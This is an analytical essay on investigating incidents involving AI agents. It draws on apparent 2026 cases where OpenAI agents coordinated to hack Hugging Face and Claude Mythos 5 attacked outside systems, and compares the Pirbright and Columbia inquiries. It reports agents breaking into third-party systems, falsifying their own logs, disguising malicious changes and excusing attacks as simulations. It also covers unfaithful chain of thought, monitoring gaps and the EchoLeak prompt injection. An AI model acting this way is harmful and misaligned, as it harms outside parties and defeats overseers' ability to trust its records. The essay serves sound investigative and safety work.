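| Transcripts | An agent's inputs, commands and results, in order | Activity lost in a crash or carried on by background programs |
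| Chain of thought | The reasoning a model wrote before it acted | Whether that reasoning produced the action |
| Staff messages | What people knew, and when they knew it | Conversations in person, or warnings that people read and didn't answer |
| Interviews | Why a decision made sense at the time, and how colleagues assembled the data | Exact times, or what a person would have said before learning the outcome |

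Two records are better evidence than one only if an error in the first wouldn't also appear in the second. Three dashboards that draw on the same log, for example, would count as a single source. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts show their stolen credentials failing on the same day. The two sides of the attack kept those records separately, so the date is about as well established as any in the case.

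Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts, and investigators discovered this only on their third visit. A laboratory therefore needs to check important entries against a log that the agent could not change.

Interviewers face hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. They should see each person separately and early, ask for the whole story before showing any logs, and then record where the logs contradict it. Investigators also need a log of their own work, because memory fades quickly. When Wijk and colleagues listed the searches they had run on their first visit to OpenAI, less than four weeks before publication, they had to add "some other sweeps we no longer recall".

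### Chain of thought as evidence

A model's chain of thought can omit what influenced its behavior, so investigators can't treat it as a complete record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. They looked only at cases where the hint changed the model's answer, which showed that the model had used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The team also trained models on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to cheat more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks their chains of thought mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

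These were older models answering fairly short questions. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more reliable when a task is too hard to do without it. An intrusion lasting several days is that kind of task, so its transcripts probably record most of the planning. They may not record the model's motives, because a model can get what it wants without writing down why it wants it.

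Anthropic's July account of its own incidents attributed much of what happened to Claude's belief that it was in a simulation. In one run, Anthropic found, Mythos 5 had reasoned correctly that publishing its malicious software package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the machines' calendars showed the year 2026. By September, Anthropic interpreted the incidents less generously. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), a Japanese report, describes this interpretation as biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The report also says Anthropic admitted that it had trusted Claude merely because Claude stated a belief.

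Investigators can test whether a stated belief explains an agent's behavior by telling the agent that the belief is false and seeing whether the behavior changes. If Mythos 5 attacked real people only because it thought they were simulated, telling it that they were real should have stopped it. Kumari reports that AISI told it so repeatedly, and the model kept attempting attacks, often after acknowledging that they could do harm. This suggests that the stated belief was at least partly an excuse. It is also a good reason to record in a timeline that "the agent wrote that the target was simulated" rather than "the agent believed that the target was simulated".

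### One clock, one timeline

Investigators usually convert every time to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and keep the original beside it. They also need to measure how far off each machine's clock was. The leading agents in the attack on Hugging Face all stopped early on Sunday 12 July UTC, when it was still Saturday evening at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Someone comparing a staff member's Saturday message with a Sunday log entry could easily mistake one moment for two.

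At OpenAI the larger problem was that each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said that it couldn't recover them all within its limits of time and computing power. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent learned the real time, for instance by checking its machine's clock. They spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 260, they would allow half a minute per step and place step 220 at about 14:10.

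They checked the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, half the predictions were within roughly 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had a close neighbour. The worst prediction, in a sparse stretch, was off by about nine hours.

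The better check compared the investigators' times with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved from its systems. The investigators were right to within seconds for the ten moments when the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten actions in between. That is encouraging, but a method that fails on a quarter of actions could still get ten out of ten right. The rebuilt times are good enough to show the day and rough hour of an action, but not which of two agents acted first when the estimates are a minute apart.

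Investigators should therefore mark each timeline entry "logged" if a system recorded the event at the time, "inferred" if they worked it out, or "recalled" if a person or company states it without producing the record. The following six entries from the OpenAI case are marked this way.

| Time (UTC) | Entry | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator rights on the package server for the first time | Recalled | OpenAI's statement; investigators saw the transcript but couldn't check that it was the first case |
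| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent starts the main message board | Logged | Times stored with the board's entries |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent first runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers | Inferred | The transcript contains the action, but investigators rebuilt the time |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once | Logged | Approximate end times of the transcripts |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | An outside process killed those agents | Inferred | They stopped together, and none had discussed running out of budget |
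| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | Logged | Hugging Face's records and the agents' failed logins |

The two entries for 01:30 on 12 July show why the marks matter. The investigators think something outside the agents ended those runs, but they don't know what, and they didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm it. If a member of staff stopped the runs after noticing the attack, OpenAI knew about it eight days before it says it made the connection. A routine time limit may have stopped them instead, in which case Hugging Face was lucky. There should be a log of who or what ended the jobs, which would show which explanation is right.

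### How complete were the OpenAI data?

The investigators' copy of the main message board held 1.2 million entries that agents had written as messages, most of them fragments of files. Reassembling the entries yielded more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI picked the first 285 or so of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for signs of the intrusion. These could show how agents attacked, but not how many declined to, because agents that read the message board and stayed out of the attack leave few of those signs. For the third visit, OpenAI used a plain text search for the board's name and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators needed these transcripts to say that over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began had joined the attack.

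To find out how much they were missing, the investigators drew messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writer of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI included this result in its invitation to the third visit, and this simple check helped change the whole inquiry.

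With the larger set, the investigators sampled 100 messages again. They traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them. For six more, they found an agent that had probably or certainly been the sender but couldn't find the action. They could not trace one message at all. (The table in their appendix lists seven messages in the middle group, so its rows add up to 101, but the number of untraced messages is one in both versions.)

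One untraced message in a random sample of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 94.6% to 99.97% for coverage, the share of all messages written by agents in the dataset. Suppose that agents outside the dataset wrote a share *p* of the messages. The chance that the sample includes at most one of theirs is (1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 5.4%. The chance that it includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.025%. Wijk and colleagues put coverage at "well over 95%", which is fair as a best guess but slightly more than the sample can guarantee. At the bottom of the interval, agents whose transcripts nobody outside OpenAI has read would have written more than 3,000 messages.

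An agent's transcript may be incomplete. The investigators estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity, and the 93 messages traced to an exact action give an interval of about 86% to 97%. Some transcripts stop too early, and others have gaps because containers occasionally reset to an earlier state, which wiped recent entries from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it had written but didn't remember sending.

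All these figures cover only the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package server. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, and nobody has measured that traffic as carefully. The intervals also assume that the tracing, which an AI did, was correct.

### Using AI to read the evidence

The investigators had little choice but to use AI, because they had 1,300 transcripts and only six days for the inquiry. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need more than thirty working years to read them all.

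The investigation's analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues never caught it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They did notice that it tended to accept the agents' own view of events. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as a routine diagnostic. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

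The analysis agents also made plainer mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't realise for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check in the time available. The investigators made mistakes too. Until the third visit, they thought part of one important agent's name referred to a phase of a project.

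Asking another copy of the same model for a second opinion is therefore a weak check, because both copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Several other checks would help more:

- Require an exact quotation and its location for every claim, and have an ordinary program confirm that the words are there.
- Have people read passages chosen at random, as well as the ones that the model recommends.
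- Hide the chain of thought from one analyst, human or AI, and ask what the actions alone suggest. This guards against adopting the agent's excuses.
- Use a model from another developer, and have a person settle the disagreements.
- Plant transcripts with known events among the real ones and count how many the model finds.

Wijk and colleagues did some of this, including spot checks and reading a few random passages. One of their results shows why counting the model's errors matters. They used the model to search every transcript for agents that had considered warning a human about the hacking. It returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. People can find the false alarms by reading those ten passages, but this doesn't show how many cases the model missed, and the finding that agents hardly ever thought of warning anyone depends on that number.

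### Anthropic's search of its past runs

Recall, the share of real cases that a search finds, is the number to ask for when a company reports on its own past. Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by Friday. It had examined 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six of them. Four of the six involved break-ins at the same organisation, and the other two each involved a different one.

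The search found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that rate is a lower bound. If the search found only half of the affected runs, there were about twelve, and if it found a tenth, there were about sixty. Anthropic's July report doesn't give the share of affected runs that the search found, so readers can't tell from the published numbers how many there were.

Reading a random sample of the runs that the search had cleared would not help much, because intrusions are so rare. If staff read 1,000 of these runs and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or more than 400 runs out of 141,006. Planting test intrusions for the search to find is more efficient. If it finds all 60 of 60 planted intrusions, it probably catches at least 95% of intrusions of that kind. However, investigators can only plant the kinds of intrusion they have thought of.

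The July report dated the earliest incident to April, but a fourth incident, from January, was found later. Accounts differ on whether it was among the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic first scanned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* suggests that it was, attributing the miss to the search used to scan them. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* places it in a separate batch that the first review had missed. Anthropic's own wording supports SecurityWeek's account. The company had relied on an agentic search, carried out by Claude, and came across the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned them and found the incident. Mynavi News likewise reports that the agentic search was used to select the roughly 140,000 runs in the first place.

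The fourth incident almost certainly lay outside the searched set, so it is not evidence of poor recall within the 141,006 runs, where recall remains unknown. The mistake came earlier, when Anthropic decided which runs could have had internet access. Planted cases would not have caught it, since Anthropic would have planted them among the runs it was already searching. A better safeguard is to build the list of runs from a source other than the model's judgement, such as billing records or network logs, and to check that every run appears on it.

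Anthropic chose the runs under pressure because it wanted to disclose quickly, and it published within a week of starting. The affected organisations were better off hearing about three incidents in July than about four in September. But a precise figure such as 141,006 makes a search sound exhaustive, and Anthropic could have prevented that impression with a sentence explaining how it had chosen the runs.

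The wider search of 481 million transcripts had two stages. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a filter for network and web addresses selected 9.2 million, just under 2%, which Claude then read. Either stage could miss real cases. If the filter kept 95% of them and Claude recognised 90% of those, the search would find about 86%. Mynavi News reports that the search found all four known incidents again. This is mildly reassuring, although the people who designed the search already knew about those incidents. Anthropic reported only that there were no others of similar or greater severity, so the search may have found lesser ones.

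The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR's eight-week agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR could therefore run its own search and compare the results with Anthropic's, a measurement Anthropic hasn't made. METR has the same problem with its own evaluations. In August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of them had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

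## Methods for tracing a failed part back to failed procedures

Investigators can usually find a faulty part once they have a timeline, but they must then decide how far back to trace the causes of the fault. They faced this decision in 2007, after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in southern England. They identified a convincing faulty part within a month, but ministers and members of parliament were still disagreeing the next year about what had caused the fault.

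### The drain at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, and an epidemic in 2001 cost Britain around £8 billion. On 3 August 2007, government vets confirmed the disease on a farm near Pirbright. Scientists did not believe the strain was circulating in nature, but laboratories at Pirbright had been working with it in July. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health (IAH) used small amounts in experiments. Merial, a vaccine company on the same site, had just grown two 6,000-litre batches.

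The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, arranged a survey of the drain that carried waste from both laboratories to a shared treatment plant. HSE's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) describes cracked pipes, tree roots growing through the pipework and unsealed manholes. HSE judged that waste water containing live virus had probably leaked into the soil. It also thought heavy rain may have made this worse, and that vehicles from a building project had probably carried contaminated soil along a road past the first infected farm.

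Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, examined for the government why there was live virus in a drain. Merial's site director told the review team that perhaps a tenth of the virus in a batch stayed in the cell debris left after processing. Merial treated the debris with citric acid before releasing it, but had no data on how well the acid worked on semi-solid waste. The debris from the two July batches would have held about ten trillion infectious units, so even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of them, about a billion would have entered the drain. The treatment plant at the far end was supposed to destroy whatever was left, which made the drain part of the containment system, although few people seem to have treated it as one.

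People on the site knew the pipes were old, and letters about replacing them went back to 2003. IAH's biological safety officer spent four years trying to get the funding agreed, while IAH, Merial and Defra, the government department responsible for farming, discussed the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility. Plans to rebuild the whole site complicated these discussions. Spratt found "a lack of urgency and ownership of risk at all levels". The safety officer also did not know that Merial expected live virus in the drain.

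Defra licensed and inspected both laboratories. It was also IAH's main customer, paying for about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright, and Spratt considered this dual role a potential conflict of interest. The Defra official in charge of the licences knew that live virus was probably entering the drain, but trusted the treatment plant to deal with it. His routine inspections did not include technical tests. The Select Committee on Environment, Food and Rural Affairs' *Minutes of Evidence* (2007) records that Hilary Benn, the minister in charge of Defra, conceded that "nobody had looked down the drains". One committee member suspected that the word "drain" was part of the problem, because it suggested a pipe for waste that was already safe.

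The physical explanation is still an inference. Nobody had found the virus in the soil around the pipes. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five genetic positions and from IAH's at six, too small a difference to tell which laboratory it came from. Spratt warned that investigators might never establish the cause. The evidence about the organisations is in some ways better than the evidence about the virus, because it includes letters whose dates anyone can check.

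### Columbia and the weight of organisational causes

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had much firmer physical evidence. During the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the damage and destroyed the wing, and all seven astronauts died. That July, engineers fired foam at a real wing panel at roughly the speed of the original strike, and the foam knocked a hole about 40 centimetres across in the panel.

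The board's August 2003 report gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the physical cause. Foam had come off on about 80% of the earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Each safe landing made the next loss of foam look more normal, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance matter. After engineers saw the strike on film, they tried several times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

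These decisions mattered because the crew might have been saved. At the board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had understood the damage early in the flight. It concluded that sending the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew would have been challenging but feasible. So the organisational failures help explain the deaths, even if one takes the foam strike as given.

The board could test the physical cause by firing more foam, but it couldn't test the organisational causes by experiment. For those it relied on emails, records of meetings and the resemblance to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers had also grown used to a recurring fault. This evidence is weaker, and hindsight bias is a danger. NASA was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and the foam stands out among those risks partly because we know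 what it did. But the board could point to specific decisions that people had questioned at the time, so its conclusion is more specific than a general complaint about culture.

### The "but for" test

Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act or condition. An investigator can do the same by picking one condition and judging whether the event would still have happened without it if everything else had stayed the same.

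The leak at Pirbright passes the test if HSE is right about the route, because a sound pipe would have carried the virus to the treatment plant. The live virus in Merial's waste passes too. The rain and the building work are harder to judge. Spratt pointed out that the pipe had probably leaked for months or years, yet nearby farms had gone almost 50 years without an outbreak from the site. Something about July 2007 must have been different, but we can't tell from the test whether it was the rain, the lorries or both.

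The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough by itself. Suppose an agent's sandbox has both a wrong firewall rule and a flaw in its package server, and the agent would have found either one. If only one had been fixed, the agent would still have escaped through the other, so the test wrongly implies that neither fault caused the escape. The usual remedy is to ask whether a condition was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the event, which makes both faults causes.

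The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. There would probably have been no outbreak if Merial had not decided to make vaccine at Pirbright, but investigators learn little from that.

AI investigators have an advantage here because they can rerun an agent, whereas the events of July 2007 can't be rerun. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in 80 of 100 replays when its task is impossible, and in 20 of 100 when the task is solvable. At most 20 of the 80 attacks would have happened anyway, so at least 60, or three-quarters, would not have happened if the task had been solvable. This result is a rate across replays, not a finding about any single run, and it holds only for the conditions of the replay.

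Replays that vary one thing at a time can still miss causes that act only in combination. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately might therefore not have revealed the problem.

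### Five whys

The car maker Toyota popularised a simpler method: ask why something happened, then ask why about the answer, and carry on about five times. For Pirbright it might go like this:

1. Why did the cattle catch the disease? Lorries probably carried contaminated soil past the farm.
2. Why did the soil contain virus? The drain leaked.
3. Why did the drain leak? It was old, and nobody had inspected it properly or replaced it.
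4. Why had nobody replaced it? IAH, Merial and Defra had not found the money.
5. Why not? They had not settled who was responsible for it.

This method takes an hour, requires no training, and helps people look beyond the broken pipe to the procedures behind it. It may be enough for a minor incident.

But a second team could answer question 2 by saying that Merial had released live virus. It would then ask why nobody had tested the acid on semi-solid waste. It might end with the fact that the company's site director was also its biological safety officer, and so had to balance safety against commercial interests. Both chains are reasonable, and a team that follows one will miss the other. Allowing several answers at each step helps, although the list then becomes a tree.

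The method also does not show which answers are guesses. The first two answers above are probable, while the fourth is supported by letters, yet they all look equally certain. Investigators should write the evidence next to each answer and not call the chain an explanation beyond the point where the evidence ends.

### Fault trees

Engineers build a fault tree from the top down, starting with the event they want to explain. They list what could produce it, then do the same for each item on the list. An OR gate joins items when any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate when all of them are needed.

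Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often an agent could reach the internet without anyone noticing. The agent has a way out if somebody has set a firewall rule wrongly, as in 1% of runs, or if the package server has a flaw it can exploit, as in 2%. It gets out unnoticed only if the connection test before the run also misses the opening, which happens one time in ten, and live monitoring misses the traffic, which happens one time in five.

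If all of these are independent, the chance that there is a way out is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%. The chance that both checks then miss it is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06%, or one run in 1,700.

Now suppose that the connection test and the monitoring use the same list of forbidden addresses. When the test misses an opening, the cause is usually a mistake in the list, so the monitoring also misses it, say, eight times in ten. Each check alone still fails as often as before, but the chance that both fail is now 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, and an unnoticed escape happens in about one run in 420. The laboratory would have underestimated the risk by a factor of four if it had assumed that the two checks fail independently.

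The mistake matters much more at AND gates than at OR gates. The chance of a firewall error, a server flaw or both is between 2% and 3% however the two are related, while the chance that both checks fail could be anywhere from zero to 10%. When a fault tree gives a very low probability for the top event, readers should check whether the branches under its AND gates share anything, such as a supplier, a password or a member of staff who looks after both.

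A capable agent makes the independence problem worse because it may try hundreds of routes until one works. A flaw that would rarely matter by accident can then matter almost every time. The probabilities in the tree therefore depend on the model being tested, so last year's figures may be useless.

Fault trees are good for finding combinations of technical faults, including ones that haven't happened yet, but they don't represent organizational failures well, such as four years of inconclusive letters about replacing a pipe. An analyst can add a box for "nobody replaces the pipe", but would have to invent its probability.

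### Layers of defence

In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when a hazard passes through holes in several layers of defence. Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes people make close to the event, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that were already there. An investigator using the model lists the layers that should have stopped the hazard, looks for the hole in each one, and asks how long it had existed and who could have closed it.

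The layers at Pirbright were the acid treatment, the pipe, the treatment plant, the control of vehicles leaving the site and Defra's inspections. Listing layers in order shows which ones a hazard can bypass. The treatment plant stood at the end of the pipe, so it couldn't stop virus that leaked out on the way. The people involved seem to have overlooked this. Spratt regarded the plant as simple and robust, although it was more than 50 years old, and Defra's regulator relied on it.

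A laboratory can check its own containment layers in the same way. A filter on the package server, however good, cannot stop an agent that leaves through another connection.

The model's weakness is that it makes the layers look separate, which can lead investigators to assume that they fail independently. At Pirbright, a shortage of agreed funding and of communication between the tenants affected several layers at once. The model also gives no guidance on where to look for holes or why they persist, so it is more useful to investigators who already know the organisation well than to newcomers.

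### CAST and the people who make the decisions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to analyze accidents. She treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, which can happen even when no part breaks. Investigators using CAST ask which controls were missing or inadequate, and why, instead of which component failed.

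The investigators first describe the loss, the hazard behind it and the limits that should have held. At Pirbright, the limit was that no live virus should leave the site. They then draw the control structure, which shows the people and equipment that could influence the hazard, from the machine up to the regulator, with the instructions passed down and the information passed back up. For each person in the structure, they establish what that person was responsible for, what they knew, and why their decisions made sense to them. Finally, they look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed, and write recommendations.

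This table applies the middle steps of the method to Pirbright. The third column is partly a reconstruction, and a real CAST team would check it in interviews.

| Controller | Responsibility | Why the decision could make sense | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merial's site director | Treating the company's waste before release | The acid was only a first step, and IAH's plant was there to finish the job | Tests of the acid on semi-solid waste |
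| IAH's biological safety officer | Safety at the institute, whose land the drain crossed | He did not know that Merial expected live virus in it, and he had already asked for new pipes | Information from Merial, and agreement on the money |
| Those funding and managing the site | Repairs and rebuilding | New laboratories were on the way, and the old drain had caused no known outbreak | A survey showing that the pipes were defective |
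| Defra's regulator | Licences and inspections | He trusted the treatment plant to destroy any remaining virus | Tests of the drain, and a formal way to escalate the risk |

No row describes a reckless person, and at least one describes someone who followed the rules. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reports HSE's finding that Merial had met its duty to treat waste before sending it to IAH. An investigator looking only for broken rules would have missed the company's part in the event.

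The last column is the most useful. Three of the four controllers lacked information about the drain, and a camera inspection of the pipe could have supplied much of it. HSE finished its investigation, including the survey, within four weeks.

CAST is slow, and it needs access to managers as well as machines. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not have completed a CAST analysis, because their terms did not cover what staff knew or decided. CAST also doesn't rank or quantify its findings, so a laboratory may end up with forty recommendations and no idea which to start with. A fault tree can help it choose. Laboratories should not do a full CAST analysis of every stray connection, and I don't expect many to do so.

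### A framework for AI agents

None of these methods was designed for an agent that writes down reasons for what it does. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose a framework with three kinds of factor. System factors come from how a developer built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to a task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent takes in information, understands it, decides and acts. Ezell and colleagues state that this category doesn't assume a human-like mind.

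| Factor | Where to look | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools | Records of how the developer built and changed the system, and logs from the connecting software |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | The user's instructions, outside material that the agent read, and details of each tool's permissions, state and errors |
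| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making and carrying out the action | The chain of thought, and the agent's responses and actions |

The framework connects each suspected cause to the records that could confirm it or rule it out. The paper shows why this is useful with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private information without its user doing anything. The public record shows that the filters around the model didn't stop the attack, but not whether Copilot failed to identify the instructions as an attacker's or identified them and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues would need the chain of thought, among other things, to find out. Without it, outsiders can't properly judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

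The same distinction applies to Claude's claim that it mistook real systems for simulations. An honest mistake would be an error of understanding, which clearer information should fix, while believing this because it was convenient would be an error of decision-making. Mythos 5 persisted after the UK AI Security Institute corrected it, which suggests the belief was convenient.

However, the evidence for cognitive errors, in the third row of the table, depends heavily on the chain of thought, which according to the paper is not always reliable. Investigators should treat a label such as "misunderstood the task" as a hypothesis to test by replay, particularly when the agent offered it as an excuse.

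The larger gap in Ezell and colleagues' framework is that it has no separate place for supervision or for the organisation above it. They take inspiration from aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that lead to them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Their framework instead starts with the design of the agent and works down to its errors.

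One of the paper's examples is the Grok chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The framework correctly classifies the cause as a change to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. But xAI also said that somebody had bypassed its review process for such changes. An investigator would want to know how one person could do that, who noticed, and whether it had happened before. The framework leaves room for these questions but doesn't prompt investigators to ask them.

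In a containment failure, the framework would count the agent's internet access as a contextual factor, under tools with too much access. It doesn't cover who approved the access, who should have checked it, or whether anybody objected. Its list of records to keep includes changes to the model and the software around it, but not staff messages or approvals. Sidhu and colleagues fill part of this gap by adding records of oversight structures and registers of the risks an organisation has chosen to accept. Such a register would have been useful at Pirbright, where Defra had tacitly accepted the risk from the drain and never formally escalated it.

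Ezell and colleagues set out to explain what agents do and which records investigators need to do so, and they say their list isn't complete. A laboratory can use their framework to investigate the agent and CAST to investigate the people around it. Filling in the framework's three categories is not enough to finish the investigation.

### The trouble with "root causes"

The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to include a "root cause analysis" in reports of serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to do one. Many safety researchers would also call the phrase itself misleading.

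Their first objection is that an accident rarely has one root cause. According to HSE, the outbreak required live virus in the drain, a leak and something to carry the soil away. If any one of these had been missing, the cattle would probably have stayed healthy. Calling one of them the root cause may help to decide what to repair first, but it doesn't mean that this cause played a special role in the accident.

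The second objection is that investigators choose where to stop. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that people tend to stop tracing causes when they run out of information, reach something familiar or find something they know how to fix. None of these means there are no further causes. Investigators often stop at "the engineer made a mistake" because it meets all three conditions.

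At Pirbright, the question of where to stop tracing causes became a political dispute. Spratt had traced the defective pipes back to inadequate funding. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* records that two ministers rejected this. One of them, Ian Pearson, said that if anyone had known about the problems with the drains, they "would clearly have been dealt with". The committee found Spratt more persuasive. Benn had made a better argument to the other committee, which was that the government had spent £31 million on the site and the drains had not come up in discussions of how to spend it.

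I think both sides were partly right, and the argument about the total budget was something of a distraction. Benn's figure suggests that money was available for some things, but the letters show that it did not reach the pipes. We need to explain why other spending could take priority over a known worry about a containment barrier for four years without anybody having to decide that the risk was acceptable. Pearson's defence is weak because people knew that the pipes needed replacing, even though they didn't know the pipes were leaking because nobody had checked.

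The third objection is that a method influences what its users find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents come from chains of causes, although the chains could be complicated. They directed investigators towards people, technology, organisation and information. An accident that came from normal variations in work, with no identifiable failure, would be hard to explain with any of them. The study covered manuals, not investigators at work, so it can't show how often experienced investigators notice things that their manual leaves out.

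Pirbright is a small example of the same effect. HSE looked for breaches of biosecurity and found many, but a breach found during an investigation is not necessarily a cause of the failure. Personnel Today reported that a third organisation on the site, Stabilitech, had no written procedures for some of its work. That was worth correcting, but neither HSE nor Spratt traced the outbreak to it.

The obvious precaution is to use two methods with different assumptions and pay attention to the findings that only one of them produces. Investigators still have to stop somewhere, and a reasonable reply to the second objection is that they can stop when they reach a condition someone has the power to change. The aim is to prevent the next accident, and tracing causes back to the invention of vaccines would not help with that.

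This rule is good, but where an inquiry stops under it depends on whom the inquiry reports to. An inquiry reporting to IAH's safety officer might have stopped at the officer's own powers and advised him to write firmer letters. One reporting to IAH's management might have recommended a new pipe. Only an inquiry that could address the government was likely to question Defra's double role. Sir Bill Callaghan clearly had that scope, because the government had asked him to review the regulation of such laboratories. Callaghan (2007) put the responsibility for managing risk on those who run the laboratories, but also thought that good regulation could bring the risk of another such escape close to zero. He did not need to choose between the operators and the regulators, because both could act.

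Investigators should ask whether anyone could change the condition, including people who did not commission the inquiry. If they can't examine that person's decisions, they should say so and pass the question on, rather than treat a limit on their authority as a finding about the cause.

### When "the system" explains nothing

An investigation can also go too far in blaming the system. When the MP Geoffrey Cox pressed Benn about the uninspected drains, Benn called it "a weakness in the system". Cox replied that it was a lamentable piece of neglect by Benn's ministry. Cox had political reasons to criticise Benn, but he had a point. Everybody at Pirbright belonged to the system, so blaming it didn't identify who had to act.

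A finding should be specific enough that a stranger could visit a year later and check whether it was still true. The stranger could check "Nobody regularly inspects the pipe between Merial's holding tank and the treatment plant" by asking for the inspection records, but would have no way to check "There was a weakness in the system." An AI laboratory that blames a containment failure on "insufficient safety culture" has the same problem as Benn. It would be more useful to say that members of the evaluation team can open a connection to the internet without anyone else's approval.

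An investigator can be specific about procedures without going back to the broken part. The statement about approvals, for example, would remain true after someone had corrected the firewall. The laboratory can use it to identify whose job has to change, though it doesn't settle whether anybody deserves blame.

The letters clarify Spratt's phrase "ownership of risk", which would otherwise be nearly as vague as Benn's, and the recommendations turn some of it into things that people could check. Defra was to make sure that the drain was fully contained and that someone inspected it regularly. The safety officers of IAH and Merial were to meet regularly. But another recommendation was for "complete clarity of responsibility and liability" across the site, and it's hard to know how a visitor would confirm that.

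Defra allowed Merial to resume production on 6 November 2007. On 19 November, a faulty valve at Merial released live virus into the shared drain, but this time the drainage and treatment system contained it. In response to a finding about communication, Defra's new licence had required the two organisations to agree on how they would share information, a condition that anyone could check. Defra let production restart without making sure they had done this. They had not, and IAH said nobody had told it that Merial was producing vaccine again.

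## A worked analysis of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

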